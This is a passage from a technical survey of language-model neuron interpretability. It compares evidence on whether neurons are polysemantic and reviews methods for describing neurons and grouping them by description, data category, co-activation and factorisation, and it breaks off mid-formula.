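In *NeuronScope*, GPT-4o first drafts broad explanations from texts that strongly activate a neuron, including every plausible cue. A second prompt splits the drafts into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". An embedding model turns each condition into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, and the condition nearest the centre of each cluster represents it. GPT-4o then rewrites each of these conditions in up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

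The researchers ran this on four layers in each of three models, taking the 200 neurons per layer that fired most often. The table gives the range of the four layer averages.

| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

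Rewriting clearly helps, but both columns of scores come from pipelines that give each neuron several descriptions, so they don't show that several descriptions are better than one. These averages may well be higher than a random sample of neurons would give, because a neuron that fires very often probably responds to something broad or to many things.

The worked examples are another reason to distrust the counts. For neuron 12,085 in layer 5 of Llama, Transluce's method produced one description, covering the names of American university towns such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. *NeuronScope* replaces it with three descriptions of the same function at different levels of generality: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and the names of towns anywhere in the world.

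All six final descriptions of neuron 8,893 in the same layer concern programming. Two describe the start of a comment. Another mentions oddly placed double curly brackets, which are probably the marks that the pipeline puts around activating tokens. None mentions calculation, the subject of the first draft. The algorithm here clusters GPT-4o's sentences about the texts, and two similar sentences are enough to make a cluster. A wordier draft could therefore give a neuron more "concepts" even if its activations stayed the same.

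### Cammarata's explanation for mixed neurons

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped build the early case against neurons through the InceptionV1 work and as a co-author of the paper by Bills and colleagues. Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron polarities had one main function, often with small related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

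The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its function step by step during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find that it responds to "iy" and "do it yourself", which seem unrelated, and might well call it polysemantic.

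Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on several choices. One is how weak an activation to count. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another is what counts as one function, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one function or two. When Cammarata looked more closely at only the strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. The tools can also make related activations look unrelated. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated because the next word was "boat" and the tool analyzed only the preceding text.

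The essay's evidence from image models is stronger, because it includes controlled comparisons. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car.

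The result for small networks conflicts with at least one theory. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best code for sparse data has one neuron per concept if there are enough neurons, but spreads each concept over several neurons if there are too few. In Cammarata's small networks, a shortage of neurons led to broader concepts instead. The proof assumes that activations are never negative, so it doesn't apply directly to gated neurons. Cammarata's experiments concern images, so neither they nor the proof settle what happens in a small language model.

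*Signal in the Noise* (2026) also found that concepts with no apparent connection interfered with one another inside current models. It changed prompts, tokens, features and neurons, and measured the effect on next-token predictions. Interventions based on interference shared by two small models also worked on larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its 70-billion-parameter version. If training packed concepts together at random, separate models should pack them differently. This result therefore fits Cammarata's claim that the mixtures aren't arbitrary, but fits less well with the claim that they are mostly harmless offshoots of one idea.

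### Goodfire's test of neurons by circuit

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed the essay with a detailed study of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides its MLP layers into experts. To test how much weak activations matter, they first ablated the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations on each forward pass (one run of the model over its input). The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

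If the loss were 2.0 before ablation, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model assigned to the correct token would typically be multiplied by e^(−0.058), a drop of about 6%. The average damage is modest, but it could be larger on particular tasks.

The percentage also leaves out each layer's shared expert, which runs on every token and which the researchers left untouched. inneratom-ai point out that the procedure keeps 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% of all active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same loss. Most activations are still dispensable, but the fraction that must be kept is larger than the headline figure suggests.

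Tigges and colleagues then asked how many functions a neuron has when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons used the output, rather than starting with whether the texts looked alike, because texts that seem unrelated may call for the same computation. They grouped firings with similar circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. The others had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

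Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A simulator predicted the neuron's activation at each token where activations were high. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
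- An agent used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative because, like a simulation score, it can be high even when a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado but has the description "American states", and one random passage in fifty mentions some other state. In a test with equal numbers of activating and random passages, the judge would still be right 99% of the time. A harder test would replace the random passages with ones about Utah and Wyoming.

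Simulation is a better test because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by ten units, and at most eight of those could be undone, a typical simulation would undo about 5.8. The ablation scoring used by Bills and colleagues is similar. The new text is also good evidence, because an agent with the wrong idea of a neuron would be unlikely to write text that exceeds its strongest natural activation. Both results concern strong activations, though, so they don't show what a neuron does the rest of the time.

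A comparison with trained features supports part of Goodfire's case. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are really single neurons, with closely matching weights and activations. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the features. This agrees with the finding of Arora and colleagues that neurons can give as sparse an account of a model's behaviour as autoencoder features do. But the transcoders also represented many interpretable concepts that matched no single neuron. Sorting neurons, however accurately, would leave these concepts without a group of their own. (Some of the extra features may reflect the transcoder more than the model, since the features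 left over after removing the neuron-like ones varied from one training run to the next.)

### Reading the output with the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at a neuron's output. A neuron's output vector is the same on every text, so the second part of their work describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A neuron can therefore make the same contribution to texts on many different subjects.

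To read that contribution they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the change in every output number for a small change in every input number. The J-lens averages the Jacobian from a given layer to the end of the model over many tokens. If *J* is that average, *U* is the unembedding and *v* is the neuron's output vector, then

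token scores = *U* · *J* · *v*

The projection onto the vocabulary in the previous section uses the same formula without *J*. It skips the later layers, whereas the J-lens includes their average effect, so the two can give different readings. For example, the toy neuron has output vector (0.5, 0, −1). Suppose that a change of (*a*, *b*, *c*) at its layer leads on average to a change of (*a* − *c*, *b*, 0) at the end.

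| Method | Vector that the unembedding receives | "2019" | "March" | "the" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | (0.5, 0, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| J-lens | (1.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

By projection the neuron promotes "2019", but once the later layers have acted it mainly promotes "March".

An average over many tokens can still misrepresent what happens at one of them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text contribute very noisy values that distort the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, clusters the activations at each layer, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and learns weights that mostly discard the noisy ones. Like the projection, both versions miss functions that no token expresses. A neuron with such a function may also appear to have one that it lacks.

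Using the J-lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This can be true even of a neuron with very mixed inputs. The "John" neuron, for example, adds the same token for both password cracking and the Gospels.

They also found that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving a neuron's output to another layer. Neurons with similar output vectors can therefore usually be grouped together even if they are in different layers, such as 10 and 25. Their third finding is that a model recalls a fact through several paths, each with neurons for related concepts, so one shouldn't expect to find a neuron for the fact itself. A label such as "John" or "password" describes one of these neurons better than "the name of a password-cracking program".

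### Whether the two sides disagree

Kopf and colleagues would probably count the "John" neuron as polysemantic, because descriptions of its inputs would differ widely, but judged by its output it has one function. Goodfire's circuits could support either view, since different earlier neurons presumably activate it in the two cases while its effect is much the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count functions by inputs or by outputs. A neuron with many kinds of input and one output is a bigger problem for someone who wants to detect a subject than for someone who wants to know what the neuron adds.

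The number of functions a neuron appears to have also depends on whether weak activations are counted. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that descriptions are most precise there. Including weaker activations, such as the Titanic neuron's response to steam engines, adds more functions, but most of them matter little to the model's predictions.

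Newer models may also have cleaner neurons than older ones, but this can't fully explain the differences. *NeuronScope* found about five concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, and the "John" neuron comes from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Likewise, Qwen3-4B, with more than two concepts per neuron, is in the same family as Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's estimate. Method accounts for at least some of these differences. Applying both kinds of count to the same random sample of neurons would show how much, but no one has done this yet. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

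They also raise a problem with measuring neurons inside experts. The model's router decides which tokens each expert receives, and the expert's neurons never run on the rest. If a neuron would respond to both computer code and recipes, but its expert receives only code, it will look like a code neuron. In two models of this design, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. In practice the neuron's function is still code, since it receives nothing else, but we can't expect neurons in a model without experts to be as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated the test on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it is handling.

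### The choice of dataset again

Within days of Goodfire's study, testingthewaters (2026) raised the objection from 2021 again in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. testingthewaters praises the study but asks which texts its results came from. A main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems, so an explanation has to hold in situations that nobody has examined yet. testingthewaters lists kinds of text to try: new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, the system prompts and constitutions that developers give models, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

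The post contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that neurons lose their functions on such texts. The concern is reasonable, though, because Goodfire's main measures come from comparisons with random text and from average loss, and unusual prompts contribute little to either. The agents' new text goes beyond the corpus, but only in the direction the description already suggests. The output side is less exposed to this problem because a neuron's output vector is the same on a jailbreak as on a news report, although later layers may use it differently.

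### Consequences for grouping

One label per polarity is a reasonable starting point for groups based on output. For groups based on input, it is safe mainly for strong activations. If Cammarata's estimates held for Llama-3.1-8B, about 64,000 of its 917,504 polarities would have two related functions, and another 18,000 to 37,000 would have a function that nobody yet understands. There would be no good reason to put the polarities that nobody understands in the nearest group, so a grouping needs an unlabeled category.

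A neuron with two functions should be able to belong to two groups, especially when someone intends to change the model. In a grouping by input, the "John" neuron belongs with both security tools and the Bible. If it were labeled only as a security neuron, someone who switched off the security group to remove knowledge of password cracking could unknowingly make the model worse at naming the author of the fourth Gospel. Adding the output description, "John", would make this side effect easy to predict.

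Switching off a group of neurons also affects texts on which they fire only weakly, as with the "bible" neurons that Choi and colleagues found. Changing a neuron only when it fires strongly would keep the edit closer to what the label describes.

An easy way to check any label is to collect exemplars from two very different sets of texts, write a description from each, and see whether the descriptions agree. Choi and colleagues drew exemplars from both chat and web pages but pooled them, so a neuron with one function in chat and another on the web still received a single description for each polarity.

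## Sorting neurons into groups by what they respond to

Researchers group neurons by what activates them in two main ways. The first is to cluster neurons with similar written descriptions, which can reveal groups that researchers didn't anticipate. The second is to collect texts of a few known kinds, such as computer code and mathematics, and label each neuron by the kind that activates it most strongly. This method needs no descriptions and takes about a minute for half a million neurons, but researchers must choose the possible labels beforehand.

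### Clustering the descriptions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues turned each of their explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then clustered the embeddings and had GPT-4 name each cluster.

The table shows how this works for six invented descriptions. Each embedding has only two numbers, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The last two columns show the grouping that minimizes the total squared distance between the embeddings and the average of their cluster, first with three clusters and then with two.

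| Description | Embedding | Three clusters | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month of May | (1, 0) | A | A |
| The word "may" when it gives permission | (0.96, 0.28) | A | A |
| Key words in formal documents | (0.8, 0.6) | B | A |
| Important terms in technical text | (0.6, 0.8) | B | C |
| Function definitions in code | (0.28, 0.96) | C | C |
| Loops in Python | (0, 1) | C | C |

Cluster C is the kind of group we want. Cluster A puts a neuron for dates with a neuron for permission because their descriptions share a word. The descriptions in cluster B are similar mainly because they are vague, and their neurons could respond to very different things. Transluce's neuron for the letters "ab" had a candidate description about official documents, and with that description it would probably have ended up in cluster B.

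With two clusters, B disappears and its members move to the other groups. The result looks tidier, but the code cluster is less useful because it now contains a neuron that may have nothing to do with code.

The right number of groups depends on what they will be used for. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct into 10, 15 and 20 groups, using the neurons' activations rather than descriptions of them. With 10 groups, there was one large group for algorithmic programming. With 20, there were several, including one for code analysis and debugging. A general writing group also split into separate groups for creative, formal and professional writing. A coarse division is enough for finding everything about programming, but changing only how the model debugs requires a finer one.

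### When the wording misleads

The same unit can end up in different clusters depending on which description is used. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of neurons and autoencoder features, reports a feature that one method described as "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values" and the public database Neuronpedia described as "function definitions in a programming context". Clustering would group this feature with mathematics under the first description and with code under the second.

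Sorting neurons by descriptions of what they respond to can group neurons that have different effects. A neuron that makes "review" more likely and one that makes it less likely can fire on the same texts and so have the same description. Sorting this way can also separate neurons that have the same effect. The description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron never mentions John, so a cluster of neurons for that name would probably leave it out.

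Vague descriptions are the hardest problem to spot in the finished clusters, because a cluster of vague descriptions still gets a name. The problem was serious in 2023, when the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored poorly. Some of the clusters may therefore reflect GPT-4's usual phrasing more than anything in GPT-2 XL.

One remedy is to remove vague descriptions before clustering. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model judges explanations of autoencoder features, with instructions to be conservative about phrases such as "things", "terms" and "important words". Such a judge would probably reject both descriptions in cluster B, leaving their neurons unlabelled until someone wrote better ones.

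### Naming the clusters

*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) identifies two problems that also apply to neurons. A language model may give a different name each time it gets the same prompt. It may also give a cluster a name that fits other clusters too. For example, "formal language" would suit cluster B, but also the neuron for "may" in cluster A. The paper argues that for most tasks the model needs information about all the clusters to name any one of them.

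*ADAG* follows this approach. Its prompt lists all the clusters together, with descriptions of the inputs that activate each one and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model must give each cluster a distinctive label of one to three words and may not use words such as "focus" or "recall". If the cluster suppresses something, the label goes inside "not[ ]". For example, a cluster that fires mainly on "Dallas" and promotes Texas and its cities gets the label "Texas". The output descriptions help to separate clusters that fire on similar texts but have opposite effects. If a cluster's members are unrelated, neither the output description nor a distinctive label can fix the grouping.

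Someone who knows what they are looking for can skip the clustering and search for the neurons closest to a query. Shone and Dunlap select neurons this way in the second part of their work, using a simple similarity search or an agent running on Anthropic's Claude. They use each neuron's top passages and J-lens output as well as its description, so the search may find neurons like "John". A search doesn't require a fixed number of clusters, but the user still has to decide how many results to keep.

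### Labelling neurons without describing them

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronMerge*, wanted groups that they could use when merging fine-tuned models. They considered written descriptions too expensive for this, and not easy to turn into a few clear categories. They therefore chose four categories in advance and collected 300 texts for each:

- general: web pages from Common Crawl
- math: mathematical texts from the Proof-Pile-2 collection
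- code: Python programs from the StarCoder dataset
- translation: English texts paired with Chinese translations

They ran all 1,200 texts through the model, cutting any text longer than 512 tokens. For neuron *j* and text *s*, they recorded the largest absolute activation at any token *t*:

*a*_j(*s*) = max over *t* of |*φ*_j(*s*, *t*)|

Here *φ*_j(*s*, *t*) is the neuron's activation at that token. They then took the set *S*_k(*j*) of the *k* texts with the highest values, with *k* = 10, and counted how many came from each category *c*:

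category(*j*) = argmax over *c* of |{*s* ∈ *S*_k(*j*) : *s* ∈ *c*}|

The vertical bars in this formula mean the number of texts in a set, and argmax means the category for which that number is largest. If a neuron's top ten contains six code texts, three math texts and one general text, its label is "code".

Gu and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the top category must lead the runner-up by at least *m* texts, and neurons that miss this margin are labeled "general". In the example, code leads math by three texts, so the neuron stays "code" if *m* is 3 but is labeled "general" if *m* is 4, even though only one of its ten texts is general.

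The method takes very little compute and storage. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has 530,432 neurons in 28 layers, computing the activations took about 65 seconds on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The results took up about 10.6 megabytes, because the method stores only each neuron's ten highest values. By comparison, Transluce's explainer and simulator cost about $21,000 for a somewhat smaller number of neurons.

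To add a category later, Gu and colleagues compare the activations from another 300 texts with the stored ones. Some old labels will then change. For example, a neuron that responds to parts of the body might be labeled "general" until medical texts replace the web pages in its top ten.

### How stable the labels are

A neuron can get a label by chance. If its activations have nothing to do with the four categories, each of its top ten texts is equally likely to come from any of them. One category will still have the most texts, with no tie, 72% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it will be math, code or translation. About 54% of such neurons would therefore get a specialised label, even if every tie counted as "general". Requiring the top category to lead by at least four texts reduces this to about 4%.

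This is a good argument for a margin when the aim is to study what neurons do, but raising the margin didn't help with merging. When Gu and colleagues raised it from 1 to 8 while merging a math model with a coding model, the math score fell from 78.80 to 76.66 and the coding score rose from 62.80 to 63.65. The average of the two was highest, at 70.80, with a margin of 1. Using the top 20, 30 or 40 texts instead of 10 left the average almost unchanged. However, these scores measure the merged model's performance, which could be equally good with many neurons labelled differently.

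Gu and colleagues tested the labels more directly on 100 randomly chosen neurons. They took each neuron's top ten texts and picked out the tokens that strongly activated it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model, then used these tokens to choose a domain for each text and rate its relevance from 1 to 5. The domain with the highest total rating became the neuron's new label, which matched the original for 72 of the 100 neurons. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 80%.

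Because the larger model was given only the activating tokens, this tests whether the tokens alone look like code or mathematics. For over a quarter of the neurons, the tokens suggested a different category than the full texts did. But both methods use the same ten texts, so the comparison can't measure how many labels would change with a new collection of texts.

A second check does address that question for translation neurons. The original translation texts came from four years of an annual machine-translation competition, WMT17–20. Gu and colleagues had also used this data to fine-tune a translation model, so they repeated the classification with texts from WMT24. The two sets of translation neurons had an intersection over union of 0.71, meaning that of the neurons in at least one set, 71% were in both. If the sets were equally large, each would contain about 83% of the other. Two random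 quarters of the model's neurons would have an intersection over union of only about 0.14. The labels are therefore fairly stable when the translation texts change.

### When a text's category isn't the reason a neuron fired

A stable label can still misdescribe a neuron's function. Gu and colleagues' translation texts contain Chinese, and the other three categories probably contain very little, so a neuron that fires on any Chinese character would get the label "translation" with either WMT collection, whether or not it helps the model translate. Gu and colleagues found more translation neurons in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B than in those of Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that Qwen's larger amount of Chinese training data may be the cause. One would expect this difference if many of these neurons detect Chinese. An easy test would be to add ordinary Chinese web pages to the general category.

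*Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports a similar problem in a pilot experiment, which used complete multiple-choice questions to try to identify subjects from a model's internal state. The states at the last token grouped by the answer letter the model was about to give instead of by subject. The researchers solved this by leaving out the answer choices. They also averaged each neuron's absolute activation over all the tokens, so that a single token couldn't determine the result, as it can when only the maximum is used.

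Using the maximum also favors longer texts. Suppose a neuron activates very strongly on one token in a thousand, regardless of the subject. A text of 512 tokens has a 40% chance of containing at least one such token, but a 60-token sentence pair has only a 6% chance. If the translation texts are shorter than the programs, some neurons will be assigned to "code" for this reason alone. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a correction that would help. It sorts the top contexts of certain neurons into five kinds of text, then divides each kind's share of the contexts by its share of all the tokens. If code makes up 10% of the tokens but 30% of the top contexts, its value is 3.

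A text-level label suits some neurons better than others. In the cases that Gu and colleagues examined, neurons in early layers tended to fire on single tokens and those in deep layers on longer stretches. A neuron that fires only on "=" may be labeled "code" or "math" depending on which texts contain its strongest activations. The instructions in *SAEVerbalizer* rule out this kind of evidence by requiring the activating tokens to share a meaning or function, not just a similar topic in the surrounding sentences. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by type of data may miss finer functions.

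Still, there is some basis for dividing MLP neurons by subject area. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons separately for mathematical problems, Python tasks and general text. Only about 8.5% of the selected MLP neurons were common to all three, compared with 26% of the units selected from the attention layers.

### One label for the whole neuron

Gu and colleagues' rule gives each neuron exactly one label, even when its top texts are mixed. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in a small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The rule would label this neuron either "math" or "general", leaving out its other function.

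Ranking texts by the absolute value of a neuron's activation lets negative activations count, but it can hide that the neuron responds positively to one kind of text and negatively to another. Suppose a neuron's activations reach 9 on Python programs and −5 on proofs. The top ten texts could then all be programs, and the list would not show the neuron's response to proofs. Keeping separate top-ten lists for positive and negative activations would prevent this.

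"General" is the least informative of the four labels. It covers neurons with a narrow function outside the other categories, such as one for football clubs, and neurons that fire on almost anything, if web pages happen to lead their top ten. If a label requires a margin, "general" also covers neurons split between code and math. Many neurons labeled "general" are therefore not useful for every task.

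Researchers who look for neurons tied to particular languages have dealt with some of these problems. The method in *Language Arithmetics* (2025) measures how often a neuron fires in each language and rescales these rates so that they add up to 1. It then computes their entropy:

entropy = −(sum over languages of *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is a language's share. If a neuron fires on 18% of French tokens, 1% of Spanish, 1% of German and none of Chinese, the shares are 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the entropy is 0.39. A neuron that fires equally often in all four languages has an entropy of 1.39. The method labels only the 1% to 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy, after removing weakly active ones.

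*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) can assign a neuron to several languages. For each pair of languages, it measures how much the neuron's activations overlap. It then splits the languages into two sets to minimize the largest overlap between a language in one set and a language in the other. The smaller set becomes the neuron's candidate languages, so a neuron could belong to both Spanish and Portuguese. This assumes that a neuron is for the languages on which its activations are unusual. A similar rule for subjects could label a neuron "code and math".

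### What each method can find

Bills and colleagues found neurons that respond to similes, and one that fires when something breaks a pattern in the text. Similes and broken patterns can occur in any kind of text, so labelling by category would scatter these neurons or put them in "general". Clustering could group the simile neurons if their descriptions mention similes. Clustering is therefore the better choice for exploring a model whose functions are not yet known.

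Labelling by category is better when the question is already fixed, such as which neurons are most active on code. It also works for a neuron that nobody can describe in a sentence, as long as its strongest activations fall mostly on one kind of text. It makes a base model easy to compare with its fine-tuned versions, because their neurons get labels from the same list, based on the same 1,200 texts. If the neuron descriptions are clustered again for each version, the new clusters may not match the old ones at all.

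*Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (2024) combines parts of both methods. Language models generate short descriptors for the sentences in a dataset, and a clustering algorithm groups descriptors with similar meanings. The researchers name these groups by hand. The method then assigns each neuron the descriptors of the sentences that activate it. The categories come from the data, so nobody has to list them in advance. However, a neuron can receive a descriptor unrelated to the words that activated it.

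Both methods examine each neuron separately, so they can group neurons that never fire together. For example, two neurons may both have the label "code" although one fires only on comments and the other only on loops.

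## Grouping neurons by how they work together

Neurons with similar descriptions may never contribute to the same answer, so some researchers instead group neurons by measuring how they act together when the model runs. They describe the groups afterwards, if at all. The simplest methods group neurons that are active at the same time. Others measure what happens when neurons are switched off together, or trace which neurons produced a particular answer.

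### Neurons that are active on the same texts

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a method called ULCMOD to divide neurons and texts into modules at the same time, rather than labelling the texts by category first.

The method starts with a table that has a row for each neuron in the model and a column for each text. Each entry is the neuron's average absolute activation over the text's tokens, rescaled so that every neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the texts. The result is *K* modules, each with a set of neurons *U* and a set of texts *S*. Every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The method looks for the division with the highest value of

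objective = *ξ* × *B*

where *ξ* is the average entry over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module, and

*B* = *K* / (sum over modules of 1 / (size of *U* × size of *S*))

The second factor keeps the modules from becoming very unequal in size. Suppose there are 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules. If each module has 50 neurons and 50 texts, *B* is 2,500. If one module has 99 of each and the other has one of each, *B* is about 2. The unequal division would score higher only if its *ξ* were more than about 1,250 times as high.

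The algorithm can't try every possible division because there are too many, so it starts from the result of K-means, a standard clustering method, and improves it step by step. It first keeps the texts fixed and goes through the neurons one at a time, moving each to the module that gives the highest value of the objective. It then keeps the neurons fixed and moves the texts in the same way. It repeats both steps until no neuron or text moves in a full round. A language model then names each module based on the texts that activate it most.

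Yu and colleagues compared ULCMOD with five clustering methods on three Qwen2.5 models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten modules.

| Method | *ξ* | *B* (millions) | Objective (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.639 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 70.7% |
| K-means in small batches | 0.624 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 73.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 0.522 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 64.9% |
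| ULCMOD | 0.702 | 35.9 | 25.2 | 75.4% |

ULCMOD was bound to score well on the objective because it is the only method here that optimises it. Its advantage over K-means also comes mostly from more even group sizes, since *B* is 74% higher and *ξ* only 10% higher.

The accuracy column reports a more independent test. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the type of a text, such as mathematics or translation, from its average activation in each of the ten modules. ULCMOD's accuracy was two percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. None of the five alternatives used random groups of neurons, which did surprisingly well in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

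The method's assumptions also limit what the modules can represent. A function that needs only a few neurons will probably share a module with something else, because *B* penalises small modules. A neuron that fires on nearly everything still has to join one module. Like labelling by category, ULCMOD ignores polarity. It also averages each neuron's activity over a whole text, which hides strong firing on a single token. Yu and colleagues evaluated the modules by their activity alone, so we don't know how removing any one of them would affect the model.

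### Combinations of neurons that share members

Putting each neuron in only one module works badly if the model uses the same neuron for several purposes. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, let groups overlap. They record the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

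*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *Z* is a feature, which gives every neuron a weight. Each column of *Y* gives the amount of each feature at one token. Suppose a layer has three neurons and two features, Monday = (2, 1, 0) and Friday = (2, 0, 1). A token with one unit of Monday has activations (2, 1, 0). A token with one unit of each, perhaps in "Monday to Friday", has activations (4, 1, 1), because the first neuron belongs to both features.

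The amounts in *Y* can't be negative, so one feature can't cancel another. This tends to produce features that correspond to recognisable parts of the data. The weights in *Z* can be negative, which suits gated neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative. The algorithm updates *Z* and *Y* in turn to reduce the squared difference between *A* and *ZY*. It keeps a fixed percentage of the weights in each feature, choosing the largest, and sets the rest to zero, so each feature consists of a limited group of neurons.

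Shafran and colleagues first tested whether the features detect concepts. They compared each feature with sentences written to fit its description and with neutral sentences, much like the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. With 100 features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, over 75% of features matched the fitting sentences more closely. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a random feature would pass about half the time. The features did about as well as published sparse autoencoders, or better. They also did better than small autoencoders trained on the same data, though Shafran and colleagues think more tuning could improve those autoencoders.

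In the second test, the researchers steered the model by amplifying a feature while it continued "I think that", using seven strengths and both signs. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and only each feature's best result counted. The factorisation beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activations on neutral texts from the average on texts about a concept. This is a good result for a method that isn't given the concepts in advance. In later layers, however, each feature's description came from the tokens it promotes when projected onto the vocabulary, so the test there partly checks whether amplifying the feature promotes those same tokens.

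The days of the week show why overlap matters. In GPT-2 Small, the features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other days. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues amplified the shared neurons and, separately, the neurons exclusive to each day. The table gives the changes in the scores of some day names.

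| Neurons amplified | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | +0.5 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | +4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.7 |
| Shared by all seven days | +5.8 | +5.7 | +5.8 | +5.4 | +4.7 |

The shared neurons promote every day of the week. A rise of 5.8 in a token's score makes it about 330 times more likely relative to tokens whose scores haven't changed. The exclusive neurons select a particular day, sometimes mostly by suppressing the others. For example, the neurons exclusive to Tuesday raise the score of "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lower the score of "Monday" by 3.3. If each neuron could join only one group, the shared neurons would have to join a single day's group or form a separate one. The group for Tuesday would then contain neurons that barely promote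 "Tuesday".

Each feature lies within a single layer, and the researchers tested fewer than 500 features per layer. The features can also change with the random starting values, so it is worth checking that a group reappears with different starting values before relying on it.

### Neurons that interact when switched off

Neurons can be active together without affecting each other's usefulness. In *Hedonic Neurons*, Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose joint ablation had a different effect from the sum of their separate ablations. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B to score documents, for example by relevance to a search query. LoRA leaves the original weights in place and learns a small correction to them. They ablated a neuron by removing its correction, so the ablation measures what the neuron gained from fine-tuning and leaves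 it with whatever function it had before.

For neurons *i* and *j*, the interaction is

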